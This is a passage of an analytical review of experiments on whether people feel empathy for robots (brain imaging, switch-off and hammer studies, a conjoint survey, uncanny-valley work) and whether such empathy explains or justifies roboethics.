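The same German researchers then used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of where the brain is active. They showed 14 people videos of somebody being affectionate or violent towards a person dressed in green, a small green robot or a green box. The box was a sensible control because, if people reacted more to the robot than to the box, a general dislike of rough handling could not fully explain their reaction.

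Later authors have drawn different conclusions from the data on these 14 people. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a 2023 review, reports similar activity for the person and the robot in three areas associated with emotion, and concludes that people use the brain's empathy circuits in response to robot pain. Cross and colleagues emphasise that violence towards the person produced more activity in the right putamen, another area involved in processing emotion, than violence towards the robot did. Both accounts can be correct, since the brain could respond alike in some areas and differently in others.

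The 2023 review's conclusion is still too strong. One of the three brain areas in the review, the amygdala, is also active when people see something threatening, so activity there doesn't prove that a viewer shared the robot's supposed pain. And researchers who find no difference in a sample of 14 may have had too few people to detect one.

Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. EEG is poor at locating brain activity but can time it to within milliseconds. They recorded 15 students, 12 of them men, looking at photographs of human and robot hands in painful and harmless situations. For example, a knife cut a finger in one picture and lay a short distance away in the matching harmless one. Each picture appeared for half a second.

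Suzuki and colleagues focused mainly on the P3, a rise in voltage that they measured between 350 and 650 milliseconds after a picture appeared. During the second half of this period, painful pictures produced a larger response than harmless ones, whether the hand was human or robotic. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.68. The difference between painful and harmless pictures therefore accounted for about two thirds of the variation left after the other factors were set aside.

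In the first half of the period, by contrast, painful pictures of human hands produced a larger response than harmless ones, with an effect size of 0.34. For robot hands the effect size was 0.06, too small to distinguish from chance. These figures alone don't show that empathy starts later for robots than for people, because an effect can be significant for human hands and not for robot hands without the two differing significantly. When Suzuki and colleagues tested this difference directly, the result fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.079), and they advise caution about it.

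There are other explanations for the later response, which was the same for both kinds of hand. In every session, Suzuki and colleagues mixed in extra trials in which students pressed a button to say whether a picture was painful. This kept the students attentive, but it also gave them a reason to sort every picture into painful or harmless. Someone can sort pictures of robot hands correctly without feeling anything for a robot. The photographs also showed each hand as its owner would see it, so a student may have reacted as though the knife were near her own finger.

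Surprise may have played a part too. Slightly earlier, between 300 and 350 milliseconds, the students' brains responded more strongly to a knife cutting a robot hand than to one cutting a human hand. Suzuki and colleagues suggest this was because a knife cutting a robot's finger looks unnatural, not because the students felt more empathy for robots. That seems right, since few people have ever seen it happen.

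If the responses reflected empathy, they would likely be larger in students who described themselves as more empathic. Suzuki and colleagues gave the students two questionnaires and found no such relationship. This is fairly weak evidence against their interpretation, because with 15 people a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to reach statistical significance, even before correcting for multiple tests, and questionnaire scores rarely correlate that strongly with brain responses.

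Chin, Haring and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy-related individual differences in brain responses to robot and human pain*, used more people and more varied pictures. They took photographs of ten human faces and ten robot faces and edited in a needle piercing the skin or casing. First they asked 63 people online to describe each face's feelings in single words. People wrote "pain" 179 times for the pierced robots and 167 times for the pierced humans. So people can say what a robot with a needle in its face would be feeling as readily as they can for a person. But they may have been describing what the picture was meant to show, as a reader might say that a cartoon character is angry. The participants also called the pierced robots "broken" 35 times, a word that wasn't among the ten most common for humans.

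Chin and colleagues then showed the pictures to 39 students in Denver, who rated the pain in each face from 1 to 5. The students gave higher ratings to faces with needles than to untouched faces, and higher ratings to humans than to robots. The needle raised the ratings by almost exactly the same amount for both, so the higher ratings for humans don't show more empathy for a pierced human than for a pierced robot. Human faces were rated higher even when nothing was touching them, apparently because the students assumed, reasonably, that a human with a blank face was more likely to be in some pain than a robot with one.

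While the students rated the pictures, Chin and colleagues shone near-infrared light through their foreheads to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. They had expected a stronger response to human pain than to robot pain, but found no difference at any of their 20 measuring points. This is very weak evidence that people respond to robots as they do to humans, because the needle made no difference to the measurements even on a human face. Chin and colleagues note that the needle was a subtle cue, that the varied faces may have hidden a pattern, and that they measured only one part of the brain.

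They did find a link with personality. Students who said they became anxious in tense situations with other people showed a stronger brain response to pierced faces and a weaker one to untouched faces, measured at one point on the left side of the forehead. This was true for both human and robot faces. Scores for concern about others did not predict these responses. If this result holds up, the brain's response to a robot that seems to be in pain may at least partly reflect the viewer's own discomfort.

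### Reluctance to hurt a robot

Another approach is to ask people to harm a robot and see whether they hesitate. Kate Darling, who studies the ethics and law of robots, did this at a workshop with Pleos, which are robot dinosaurs. According to Coeckelbergh, the participants named their dinosaurs and played with them, and then Darling asked them to torture and kill the robots. Most hesitated. In a later experiment, Darling asked people to smash hexbugs, small toys that look nothing like a person. They hesitated more when she had given the toy a name or a life story.

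Reluctance is harder to dismiss than a remark on the internet, because the person has to decide what to do. But Darling's workshop had no comparison group, and people may hesitate to smash an elaborate toy they were just playing with for other reasons, such as thinking it wasteful or being embarrassed to go first with everyone watching. Some would presumably have hesitated to smash a music box too. The hexbug experiment is better in this respect because everybody had the same kind of toy to destroy, so a dislike of breaking things can't explain why some hesitated more than others.

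People can feel compassion for a robot and still obey orders to give it electric shocks. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues repeated a study by the psychologist Stanley Milgram. Milgram had told people to give a "student" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake, but the student acted as though they hurt. In Milgram's version, 40 percent of participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts. When the student was a robot, everyone did. Yet the participants also showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, which Bartneck and his colleagues would have missed if they had counted only who pressed the last switch.

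In another of Bartneck's experiments, all the participants followed an instruction to destroy a tiny robot with a hammer, and most giggled or laughed while hitting it. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the laughter may have released tension, as it seems to have done for some of Milgram's participants. Some may also have enjoyed hitting a toy.

In their own experiment, Horstmann and colleagues wanted people to choose freely whether to switch off a robot. Each of 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With some, Nao joked, told them about its birthday and said it looked forward to seeing them again. With the others, it was polite and businesslike. The experimenter, who secretly controlled the robot from another room, then announced over a loudspeaker that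 they could switch it off if they liked. Nao begged about half the participants not to, and said it was scared that it would stay dark.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the Nao robot on, compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The plea clearly changed what some people did, although most of those who heard it still switched the robot off.

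Horstmann and colleagues asked the 14 people who didn't switch the robot off to explain why, and some gave more than one reason. Eight said they felt sorry for Nao because it was afraid, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Three said the choice was theirs, two wanted to see whether the conversation would go on, two were worried about doing something wrong, and one was surprised. So of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, at most eight, or about one in five, left it on out of pity. Others may have felt sorry for it and still switched it off, but the published reasons cover only those who left it on.

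People can respect a robot's wishes without feeling empathy for it. If a stranger on a train says "please don't sit there", most people will sit somewhere else without sharing the stranger's feelings. The six who mentioned Nao's will may have been polite to it in the same way. Obedience to the experimenter probably made participants more likely to switch Nao off. They rated whether the loudspeaker announcement had sounded like a request or a free choice, and their average rating was close to the middle of the scale, so some must have thought the experimenter wanted the robot off.

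Among people who switched Nao off, those who heard its plea waited 10.0 seconds on average, compared with 4.7 seconds for those who didn't. After the plea, people waited 14.4 seconds if Nao had been businesslike and 6.2 seconds if it had been chatty, the opposite of what we'd expect if affection caused the delay. Horstmann and colleagues think the businesslike robot's outburst contradicted what people had concluded about it, so they needed time to make sense of it. This is a good explanation, and it means a long pause can be a sign of puzzlement. People who liked the robot more were more stressed after the decision but didn't take longer to make it.

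Marieke Wieringa, a doctoral researcher at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues asked people to shake a robot that sometimes made pitiful noises, according to heise's *Study: Can humans feel compassion for robots?*. People felt guiltier when the robot seemed to be in pain. A general dislike of rough handling can't explain the difference, because they shook the robot in both cases. But the noises could also have made people think they were breaking the robot, and guilt about damaging a laboratory's equipment might feel much the same.

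Another possibility is pretence. A father at a dolls' tea party will apologise to a doll for spilling tea on her, while knowing she is only a doll. Some of Horstmann's participants may have been pretending too when they left Nao on, playing along with its act. This would be hard to tell from a video, since they knew they were being filmed and had nothing to lose by leaving the robot on. An experimenter could make leaving it on inconvenient, for example by keeping people waiting in the room until the robot was off. Those who were only pretending would probably give up sooner than the others.

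### A week with Cozmo

Most people have spent their lives among other people and almost no time with robots. Cross and colleagues thought this might explain why people respond less to a robot's apparent pain than to a person's, and that the difference might shrink once they knew a robot better. They registered this prediction publicly before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

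The 26 students in the final sample each took home a Cozmo, a palm-sized robot with a small screen for a face and arms like a forklift's. The researchers asked them to spend at least half an hour a day with it for five days. Before and after, they lay in a brain scanner and watched films in which either a woman or a Cozmo seemed to receive painful or pleasant electric shocks. The shocks were fake. The woman was an actor, and the robot was playing one of its built-in animations, such as rolling backwards with its arms raised.

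The test relied on a brain area usually responding less to something it has just responded to. If seeing human pain and seeing robot pain involve the same brain processes, a film of the woman in pain should weaken the response to a film of Cozmo in pain shown straight after. Cross and colleagues predicted that, in the brain areas that are active when people see others in pain, this weakening would be greater after the week with Cozmo.

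It wasn't, and those areas also didn't respond more strongly to Cozmo's pain after the week than before it. The students rated their sense of overlap with the robot at 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, both before and after the week. In two areas that process touch, the change over the week was smaller for the robot than for the woman, the opposite of what would be expected if the students were growing closer to the robot.

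This result fits the Pleo experiment, in which ten minutes of play made no difference. Cross and colleagues were testing whether the students' response to Cozmo would change, so the result doesn't show that the students felt nothing for the robot. The experiment may also have given friendship little chance to develop. The students spent a little over three hours with Cozmo on average, whereas people form attachments to pets over months or years. Six students spent less than two hours with it, although leaving them out didn't alter the findings. Nearly 90 percent of Cozmo's behaviour also gave mixed emotional signals, while a dog's emotions are much easier to read.

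One change did appear, in an area towards the top and back of the brain. Before the week, this area responded more strongly to the robot than to the woman, and afterwards the difference was smaller. Cross and colleagues had not chosen this area for their test of empathy. The simplest explanation is that Cozmo was no longer new, so some of what researchers record when people first see a robot may be a response to novelty.

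### Robots compared with people

People give robots lower ratings than humans when researchers ask about both. Suzuki's students rated the pain in the pictures and their own unpleasant feelings, and these ratings differed more between painful and harmless pictures when the hands were human. Cross's students rated the intensity of the pain or pleasure in each film on a scale that went up to 5, and their median rating was 3.9 for the woman and 2.6 for Cozmo. In the Milgram-style experiments, far more people were willing to give the maximum shock to a robot than to a person. The brain studies are less consistent. The fMRI study with Pleo found a stronger response to the human in one brain area, Suzuki and colleagues found equal responses in the later part of the P3, and Chin and colleagues found no measurable difference.

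Cross's students were rating what they saw in the films, which may not match what they felt, so the Cozmo ratings don't show that people have two thirds as much empathy for a robot as for a person. The woman was also better at acting. When the researchers were choosing their films, they had other people rate them on a scale where −5 meant the most painful. The woman's most extreme pain scored −4.75 and Cozmo's −3.25. A fairer comparison would pair the robot with a person whose pain was just as hard to read.

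The samples are also small. The fMRI study with Pleo had 14 people, Suzuki's had 15 and Cross's had 26. Horstmann's had 85, but only about 21 for each version of the robot. Small studies easily miss real differences, so they are weak evidence that people respond to robots and humans in the same way. When they do find an effect, they tend to exaggerate its size, so Suzuki's figure of 0.68 may be too high. Many of the participants were university students, and Horstmann and colleagues say that most of theirs were on technical courses. In their experiment, people who disliked robots took about as long to switch Nao off whether or not it pleaded. A sample with more such people might well have produced a smaller effect.

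There was little other evidence to make up for this, at least until recently. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (Harris and Anthis, 2021) lists the 294 publications that Harris later searched for mentions of science fiction. Psychologists were the lead authors of only 20 of them, and Harris and Anthis describe the data on people's attitudes as limited.

Most participants in these experiments watched films or looked at photographs rather than seeing someone hurt a real robot in front of them. Even Cross's students, who had a Cozmo at home, saw it appear to be in pain only on a screen. Films show everyone the same thing, but people also cry at films about fictional characters, so a viewer who is upset at seeing Pleo choked may be responding as she would to a sad cartoon. If the robot were in the room, she might pity it more because she could help it, or less because she could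 see the seams in its plastic skin.

According to the 2023 review of brain research, early findings on empathy between people and robots outside the laboratory are mixed. Horstmann and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers put a Nao robot in a semi-public place and watched how passers-by treated it. The same type of robot had begged participants for its life in Horstmann and colleagues' own experiment. Some passers-by were curious, polite or concerned about the robot, while others were rude to it.

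## Does a robot have to look human to arouse empathy?

People have felt sorry for Pleo, a robot that looks like a dinosaur, and Spot, one that looks like a dog, so a robot doesn't have to look human to arouse some pity. But a human shape might still make the feeling stronger or more common. If it doesn't, there is little reason to say that roboethics rests on empathy for human-like machines in particular.

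A robot can resemble a human in its body or in its behaviour. Experiments that compare different robots often vary both at once, which makes it hard to tell whether people are reacting to the body or the behaviour.

### Robots with different bodies

In an online experiment by Riek, Rabinowitch and colleagues (2009, *How anthropomorphism affects empathy toward robots*), people empathised more with human-looking robots than with mechanical ones. The 120 participants saw humans mistreat four robots that ranged from mechanical to human-looking. The questions included how sorry they felt for each robot and which one they would save in an earthquake (Darling, Nandy and Breazeal, 2015, *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*).

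A viewer might choose to save the humanoid robot without feeling empathy for it, simply because it looks expensive. Price is less likely to explain why a viewer feels sorry for a robot. But the four robots are bound to differ in more than how human they look, so comparing them provides only moderate evidence that looking human caused the difference in viewers' responses.

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, avoided this problem by describing artificial beings in words. They ran a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. People will probably say they care about both a phone's battery and its camera if you ask about each, but their choices between pairs of phones with different features show how much each feature counts.

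Each of 1,163 people in the United States made 13 choices between two imaginary beings, each time picking the one that it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions each person saw covered seven of 11 possible features, and the level of each feature varied at random. One being might have a human-like body and express no emotion, while the other had no body and expressed emotion "to a great extent". Over thousands of descriptions, the beings with human-like bodies were on average no cleverer, kinder or more emotional than the others, so if people chose them more often, it must have been because of the body.

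The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that people would choose a being.

| Feature | Levels compared | Added chance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on moral judgments | Not at all, to a great extent | 23.7 |
| Expressing emotions | Not at all, to a great extent | 22.1 |
| Recognising emotions | Not at all, to a great extent | 18.4 |
| Cooperating with humans | Not at all, to a great extent | 17.6 |
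| Body | None, human-like | 15.9 |
| Trying to avoid damage | Not at all, to a great extent | 12.2 |
| Using human language | Not at all, to a great extent | 11.3 |
| Autonomy | Not at all, to a great extent | 10.6 |
| Purpose | Various non-social purposes, companionship | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Complexity of its program | Not at all, to a great extent | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | Somewhat, to a great extent | 8.4 |

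A human-like body has the fifth-largest effect, although Ladak and colleagues name it first when they summarise the largest effects. Part of its effect comes from having a body at all, since a robot-like body added 6.6 points and the human shape added about 9 more. If the effects simply add up, people would choose a robot-like machine with a conscience over a human-looking machine without one by about 14 points.

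The exact ranking is less certain than the table suggests. The differences between a human-like body, cooperation and recognising emotions are small enough to be due to chance. A human-like body and expressing emotions "to a great extent" also can't be compared on a common scale, and different wording might have changed the order. More importantly, participants only read the words "human-like physical body", which is a much weaker experience than watching a face wince, so the experiment may well underestimate the effect of appearance.

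The study also measured a judgment about harm rather than a feeling. Someone who saw nothing wrong with smashing either being still had to pick one. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AI threatening and give it moral consideration only if it has good intentions. If so, the machine with a conscience ranked highest partly because it seemed safe, which has little to do with pity.

When the researchers asked 20 other people to explain their choices, almost half said they had picked beings whose features made them seem more human. Those features could easily include a conscience or a show of emotion as well as a body.

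### What appearance changes, and what moral outlook changes

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, returned to real machines. They recruited 201 people online and showed each one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of somebody mistreating a robot. The robots were a mechanical spider, a simple two-legged machine and a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Viewers rated the spider as clearly less human than the other two, but the difference between the two-legged robot and the humanoid was too small to distinguish from chance.

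Anger followed the same pattern. People who saw either two-legged robot reported about 1.1 points more anger than people who saw the spider, and anger differed very little between the two-legged robots. Viewers were also more willing to accept either of them as a buddy than the spider. They were more willing to confide in the humanoid than in the spider, but this difference wasn't clear for the simpler walker.

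Yang and colleagues also measured moral outlook with a questionnaire about five moral concerns. They subtracted each person's score for loyalty, authority and purity from the score for preventing harm and being fair, called the result "progressivism", and split the sample at the middle. The more progressive half were more willing to be physically close to the robot, for instance to stand next to it (5.97 against 5.46 on average). Outlook made no clear difference to participants' anger or to the other kinds of distance. The robot's appearance did not clearly matter more to one half than to the other.

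From this, and from what viewers wrote, Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot's human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to it, and that people's moral outlook shapes how they reason about it. The second conclusion depends on the researchers' interpretation of the written answers. Less progressive viewers of the two-legged robots wrote mostly about the attackers' bad character, and about 40 percent of these viewers supported some legal protection. More progressive viewers tended to say that robots might need laws once they became sentient. But these viewers also wrote about bad character, so the contrast isn't sharp.

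The part about human likeness has a more serious problem, because the robots were treated differently. In the spider's video, a person methodically tore off its legs one by one. In the other two, people laughed at the robots, kicked them and pushed them over. Several viewers assumed that the person with the spider was testing how it would cope with missing legs, and it is reasonable to be less angry about a test than about bullying. However, the spider was damaged the most, so it should have aroused the most anger if only the amount of damage mattered. To isolate the effect of appearance, the videos would have to show all three robots being kicked and laughed at in the same way.

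### Does a nearly human robot repel people?

The most lifelike robot may not arouse the most empathy. In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people warm to robots as the robots become more human-like, but suddenly find them creepy when the likeness is almost convincing. If designers could make the likeness perfect, he thought, people would warm to it again. He called this dip in warmth the uncanny valley. A cartoonish robot with round eyes would be on the near side of the valley, and a robot with realistic skin whose smile arrives half a second late would be at the bottom.

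A common explanation is that a human-looking face leads us to expect human movement, and we are disturbed when it doesn't come. We don't expect a vacuum cleaner to move like a human, so it doesn't disturb us in this way.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, say that the evidence for the uncanny valley hypothesis is mixed. They report that recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, suggest there may be no valley as such. People do react badly to some human-like robots, but this depends on whether particular features clash, on the situation and on the viewer. People who score high on neuroticism, for example, are more susceptible, and the eeriness fades with repeated exposure. It is therefore safer to say that certain mismatches unsettle people than that all robots repel people at a certain level of human likeness.

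The same paper reports eeriness ratings for the spider, the simple walker and the humanoid, evidently from the same 201 people, since their ages and sexes match exactly. The simple walker scored highest, but this is weak evidence for the clear uncanny valley that Yang and colleagues describe. Viewers said the simple walker sent more of a chill down their spines than either of the others, but its lead over the humanoid on eeriness itself could be due to chance. If anything, it also looked less human than the humanoid, and nobody would mistake either of them for a person, so neither was in the range that Mori had in mind. Viewers also gave these ratings after watching somebody abuse the robot, and the abuse may have unsettled them more than the robot's appearance did.

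More important for empathy, the eeriest robot aroused as much reported anger as the humanoid. Software that analysed viewers' faces through their webcams detected more brief angry expressions at the simple walker than at the other two robots. But the average was only 0.16 expressions per viewer, so at most about one viewer in six showed any, and a few very expressive people could have produced the difference. The results give no sign that finding a robot creepy stops people from objecting to its mistreatment. The videos did not test whether this holds for a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a person.

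Ladak and colleagues report that the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner found machines become creepy when people perceive emotion in them. Yet expressing emotion was also one of the two features that did most to make harming a machine seem wrong, which is another reason to separate creepiness from lack of concern.

### A toy bug called Frank

Darling's experiment with hexbugs is the best test of whether people can care about a robot that doesn't resemble them. She and her colleagues asked 101 people to observe a hexbug, a toy that scuttles like an insect, and then told them to hit it with a mallet. The researchers timed how long each person hesitated, and counted a refusal as longer than the longest wait.

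Some participants first read a short text. In one version, the toy was called Frank, was friendly but easily distracted, and liked the colour red. In the other, it had no name or personality and was called only "this object", which had been around the laboratory for a few months, had recently got out of the building and had been behaving oddly ever since. The remaining participants read nothing.

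People waited 3.5 seconds on average without a story, 5.4 seconds after reading about Frank and 6.1 seconds after reading about the nameless object. So a history was enough, without a human name or a favourite colour. However, the statistical support for both increases is thin. They only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.045 and 0.047), and Darling and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. Neither increase would have reached the threshold in an ordinary two-tailed test.

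Participants hesitated for an average of 4.8 seconds over moving bugs and 5.1 over still ones, although the researchers had also expected movement to make them hesitate longer. Nearly all of the effect of stories came from the still bugs, where a story raised the wait from 2.6 to 6.5 seconds. With moving bugs, the difference was small and could be due to chance. Some participants said they disliked cockroaches, so the scuttling may have put them off. Darling and colleagues also suggest that people who had just read about Frank's adventures were disappointed by how little the real toy could do.

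People might wait longer out of puzzlement instead of pity, as they probably did when Horstmann's businesslike Nao began to plead. To tell pity from other reasons for waiting, Darling and colleagues gave everyone a questionnaire about empathy. People who scored high on empathic concern, a tendency to feel compassion for others, waited 6.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.6 for the rest. Among people whose bug didn't move, those with more empathic concern waited longer only if they had read a story. Puzzlement doesn't explain why compassionate people waited longer, since there is no obvious reason they should be more easily confused.

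In an interview in Lalji's *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?* (2015), Darling said that the story had "a huge effect on the high-empathy people". The published figures are more modest. For still bugs with a story, the correlation between empathic concern and waiting time was 0.37, so empathic concern accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how people ranked by waiting time. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the experiment, and refusing to hit Frank might well have led some to describe themselves as more compassionate than they would have beforehand.

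Darling and colleagues note that people often give human names to robots they have become attached to, so outside the laboratory the attachment may well come before the name. Their experiment addresses this problem because they assigned the stories at random to people who had no earlier attachment to the toy.

### Robots that resemble animals

Darling told Lalji that people respond to robots as they do to animals, which would explain why Pleo and Spot aroused pity without looking human. People have long been fond of four-legged animals that can't speak, and a machine that whimpers like a puppy can arouse the same fondness. Some people who watched the Unitree robot compared it to a mistreated pet, even though it had a human shape. However, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this robot "fully humanoid" in one place and "four-legged" in another, so their account of why viewers thought of animals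 isn't very reliable.

In an experiment by Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary that Ladak and colleagues summarise, children showed more moral consideration for a robot dog that appeared to move on its own than for one that a person controlled. The dog was robotic in both cases, so the children were responding to whether it seemed to act for itself.

The Japanese city of Nanto gave the robot seal Paro a household registry in 2010, according to Harris and Anthis. A city can have reasons other than affection for doing this, such as publicity.

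A robot does not need a human body to arouse empathy, but having one probably helps. Ladak and colleagues cite a finding that people considered it more wrong to harm a humanoid robot than an animal-like one.

### Seeing a mind because of the harm

So far it has seemed that a robot's features make people see it as able to suffer, and that they then object when someone hurts it. The order can also be reversed, because we usually think of cruelty as having a victim and tend to assume there is one when the cruelty is obvious. For example, if you come across a man cursing and beating something under a blanket, you will probably assume it is an animal, though you have seen only the man.

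If people do this with robots, mistreating a machine could itself make it seem to have a mind, whatever it looks like. Ladak and colleagues summarise several experiments that suggest this. Two teams, led by Dennis Küster and Adrian Ward, found that people gave visibly damaged robots more moral consideration than undamaged ones. Tetsushi Tanibe and his colleagues found that people who saw somebody help a damaged robot thought it more capable of having experiences, although nobody was mistreating it. Perhaps seeing a robot treated kindly makes people think it can suffer, just as seeing it treated cruelly does, because we don't normally comfort things that feel nothing.

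These experiments show that harm or help can change what people attribute to a robot, but not that the effect is large or that it explains most of the pity people feel. In the conjoint experiment, a robot's attempts to avoid damage had one of the smaller effects, though avoiding damage is different from having been damaged. People can also see a mind in a robot without feeling for it, just as they can believe that a wasp feels pain and still swat it.

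Appearance may affect pity and the perception of a mind differently. Kuster and Swiderska (2020), in *Seeing the mind of robots*, describe a human-like face as an exceptionally strong cue for attributing mental abilities to a machine. Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people popular videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner. But their results suggest that unexpectedly human-like abilities may do more than looks to make people see a mind, while looks may attract more compassion. A robot that opens a door might therefore seem clever without arousing pity. The robots in these videos differed in many ways at once, however, so this still needs testing.

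### Which causes have the best evidence?

Expressed emotion has the best support as a cause of empathy. In Horstmann's experiment, every participant met the same model of robot, and far more people left it on if it said it was afraid of the dark. Wieringa also compared a robot that seemed distressed with one that didn't. According to Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?*, she needed only a pitiful sound, sad virtual eyes or trembling arms. Both experiments changed the robot's behaviour but not its body, so the body is unlikely to explain the results. The conjoint experiment supports the same conclusion with a completely different method. Some of Horstmann's participants were responding to the robot's request rather than its fear, but that can't explain the response to trembling arms, which involve no request.

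The evidence for appearance is also fairly consistent, since Riek's viewers, Yang's viewers and Ladak's readers all favoured the more human-like machines. It is weaker evidence that appearance caused the preference, because Riek and Yang compared robots that differed in other ways, and Ladak's participants read about the bodies without seeing them. A human look probably adds to people's concern, but less than its prominence in discussions of robots suggests.

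Stories have the next strongest support. Darling's result is interesting because the toy was so simple, but it needs repeating with more people and more than one kind of robot. Movement by itself has the least support as a cause of empathy. People were no slower to hit the hexbug when they saw it scuttle, and children cared more about the robot dog when it seemed to decide where to go, which involves apparent independence as much as motion.

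The observer's disposition surely matters to some extent, but researchers disagree about which traits are involved. Empathic concern predicted hesitation to hit the hexbug. In the Pleo experiment, people who tend to get absorbed in fictional characters reacted more strongly, while in Chin's brain study it was people who get anxious in tense situations. Riek and Suzuki found no link with general empathy. When researchers try several questionnaire scales and a different one predicts the response each time, some of the links are probably due to chance. The situations may also call on different traits, such as imagination for watching a film about a robot dinosaur and compassion for deciding whether to hit a robot with a mallet.

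A frightened voice and a sad face are also human-like, so this evidence is much weaker against the idea that empathy comes mainly from human-like behaviour than against the idea that it comes mainly from a human body. The behaviour need not be distinctively human either, since dogs also whimper and tremble.

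## Does empathy explain roboethics, or justify it?

Many people feel empathy for a robot that whimpers or begs. Someone who says that roboethics is "grounded in" this empathy could mean that it led people to take up the subject, that it keeps them interested, or that it gives a reason to accept the field's conclusions. These claims need different evidence. For example, if a doctor went into cancer research because her mother died of cancer, her grief explains her choice of career and may help her keep going, but it isn't evidence about whether the drug she is testing works.

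### Why people took up the subject

Veruggio, a founder of roboethics, wrote that he wanted robotics to avoid the example of nuclear physics, which had faced its ethical questions only under pressure. The public was already asking whether robots could be dangerous to humankind, and he says roboticists started the discussion because they felt responsible for their work. These reasons all concern what robots might do to people, and he never mentions pity for a machine as a motive.

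People's stated motives can differ from their real ones, and an engineer who felt sorry for his robot might well have left that out of a conference paper. Empathy for human beings may also have moved the founders, since anyone who worries about a patient injured by a surgical robot probably feels for the patient. But that kind of empathy would support medical ethics just as well.

Empathy for a robot was the starting point for at least one later researcher. In *Do we love robots more than animals?*, Darling recalls buying a Pleo, the toy dinosaur used in later experiments, and asking a friend to hold it up by the tail. Pleo squirmed and whimpered until Darling grew uncomfortable and asked the friend to put it down. Then she petted it to make it feel better. She says this sparked her interest in why people treat robots like living things when they know they are machines. She did not conclude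 that she owed Pleo anything, and she writes in the same essay that robots suffer no differently from a kitchen blender.

Researchers may also have taken up the subject because of other people's feelings. Harris describes a 2003 study in which Batya Friedman and her colleagues analysed online discussions of Sony's robot dog Aibo. Twelve percent of the forum members affirmed that Aibo had moral standing. Harris thinks the researchers may have included moral standing in their analysis because the members were already talking about it. If so, the researchers didn't need to feel pity for Aibo themselves. The forum members may not have felt any either, since a person can attribute moral standing to a robot dog without pitying it.

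Some writers came to consider robots' moral standing for reasons that have little to do with empathy. Luciano Floridi, whose definition of a moral patient requires no mind, extended environmental ethics to anything made of information. In one of his examples, a boy in a dumping ground smashes the windscreens of abandoned cars. Floridi blames the boy for failing to respect the objects, and does not appeal to sympathy for the cars. When Harris considers why the literature on AI rights grew, he lists the influence of earlier authors, technology, the news and the general growth of academic publishing, but not empathy. He leaves open why the pioneering authors began writing about the subject, and suggests interviewing them to find out.

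There is less evidence about whether empathy keeps people interested. Darling reports that over 80 percent of Roomba vacuum cleaners have names, and that some owners turn down a new machine because they want their old "Meryl Sweep" back from the repair shop. Attachment clearly sustains some people's care for a particular robot. But a field of research also depends on grants, jobs and journals, which can continue after people's feelings fade. Christoph Bartneck, who had people give electric shocks to a robot in 2005, was still studying the abuse of robots in 2020. Harris reports that he told a radio interviewer that year that "it makes absolutely no sense to feel sorry" for a robot. He was interested in what the abuse reveals about people.

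### Bryson and Kime on identification

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who argues that robots are property, gives empathy a much larger role than the founders did. In *Just an Artifact* (2011), she and Philip Kime try to explain why people have exaggerated fears and hopes about artificial intelligence, and why some feel they have obligations to machines.

One argument starts from the idea that one function of ethics is to hold a society together. This works best if people restrain themselves. If only the threat of punishment prevented crime, a large part of the population would have to join the police, and somebody would have to police them too.

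People restrain themselves because they feel obliged to others, and Bryson and Kime think this feeling depends largely on identification, or seeing another being as like oneself. They use "empathy" and "identification" almost interchangeably. People tend to feel most obliged to their families, then to neighbours and others they have something in common with. Bryson and Kime call identification the "proximate" mechanism, meaning the immediate cause of the feeling rather than the reason humans evolved to work this way.

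People identify with computers more than they should because they have a mistaken view of what makes someone human. For most of history, the things most like humans were other animals, so people defined humanity by what they thought animals lacked, chiefly language and reason. They came to undervalue the emotional and bodily side of life, which they share with animals. A computer that uses language or solves problems therefore seems to have what makes us human.

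Bryson and Kime see two dangers in this. People may mistake the machine for a member of their society and misjudge what it can do and how it might harm them. For example, they may expect a chess program to want power because a human champion might. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, contained no representation of power or human society. People may also overvalue the machine when they weigh their obligations. A family might pay to repair their grandmother's companion robot with money that could have bought her a month of visits from a nurse.

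Bryson and Kime therefore accept that people identify with machines and feel obliged to them, but deny that the machines deserve this sense of obligation. They suspect that some philosophical arguments are rationalisations. Many people think it would be wrong to unplug a conscious computer, and they suggest these people feel obliged first, are embarrassed by it, and then look for a justification. In their view we owe AI at most "the same respect we owe libraries, books, architecture and works of art", and only so far as it carries our culture. Often we owe it less protection than we owe a painting, because we can back up a program.

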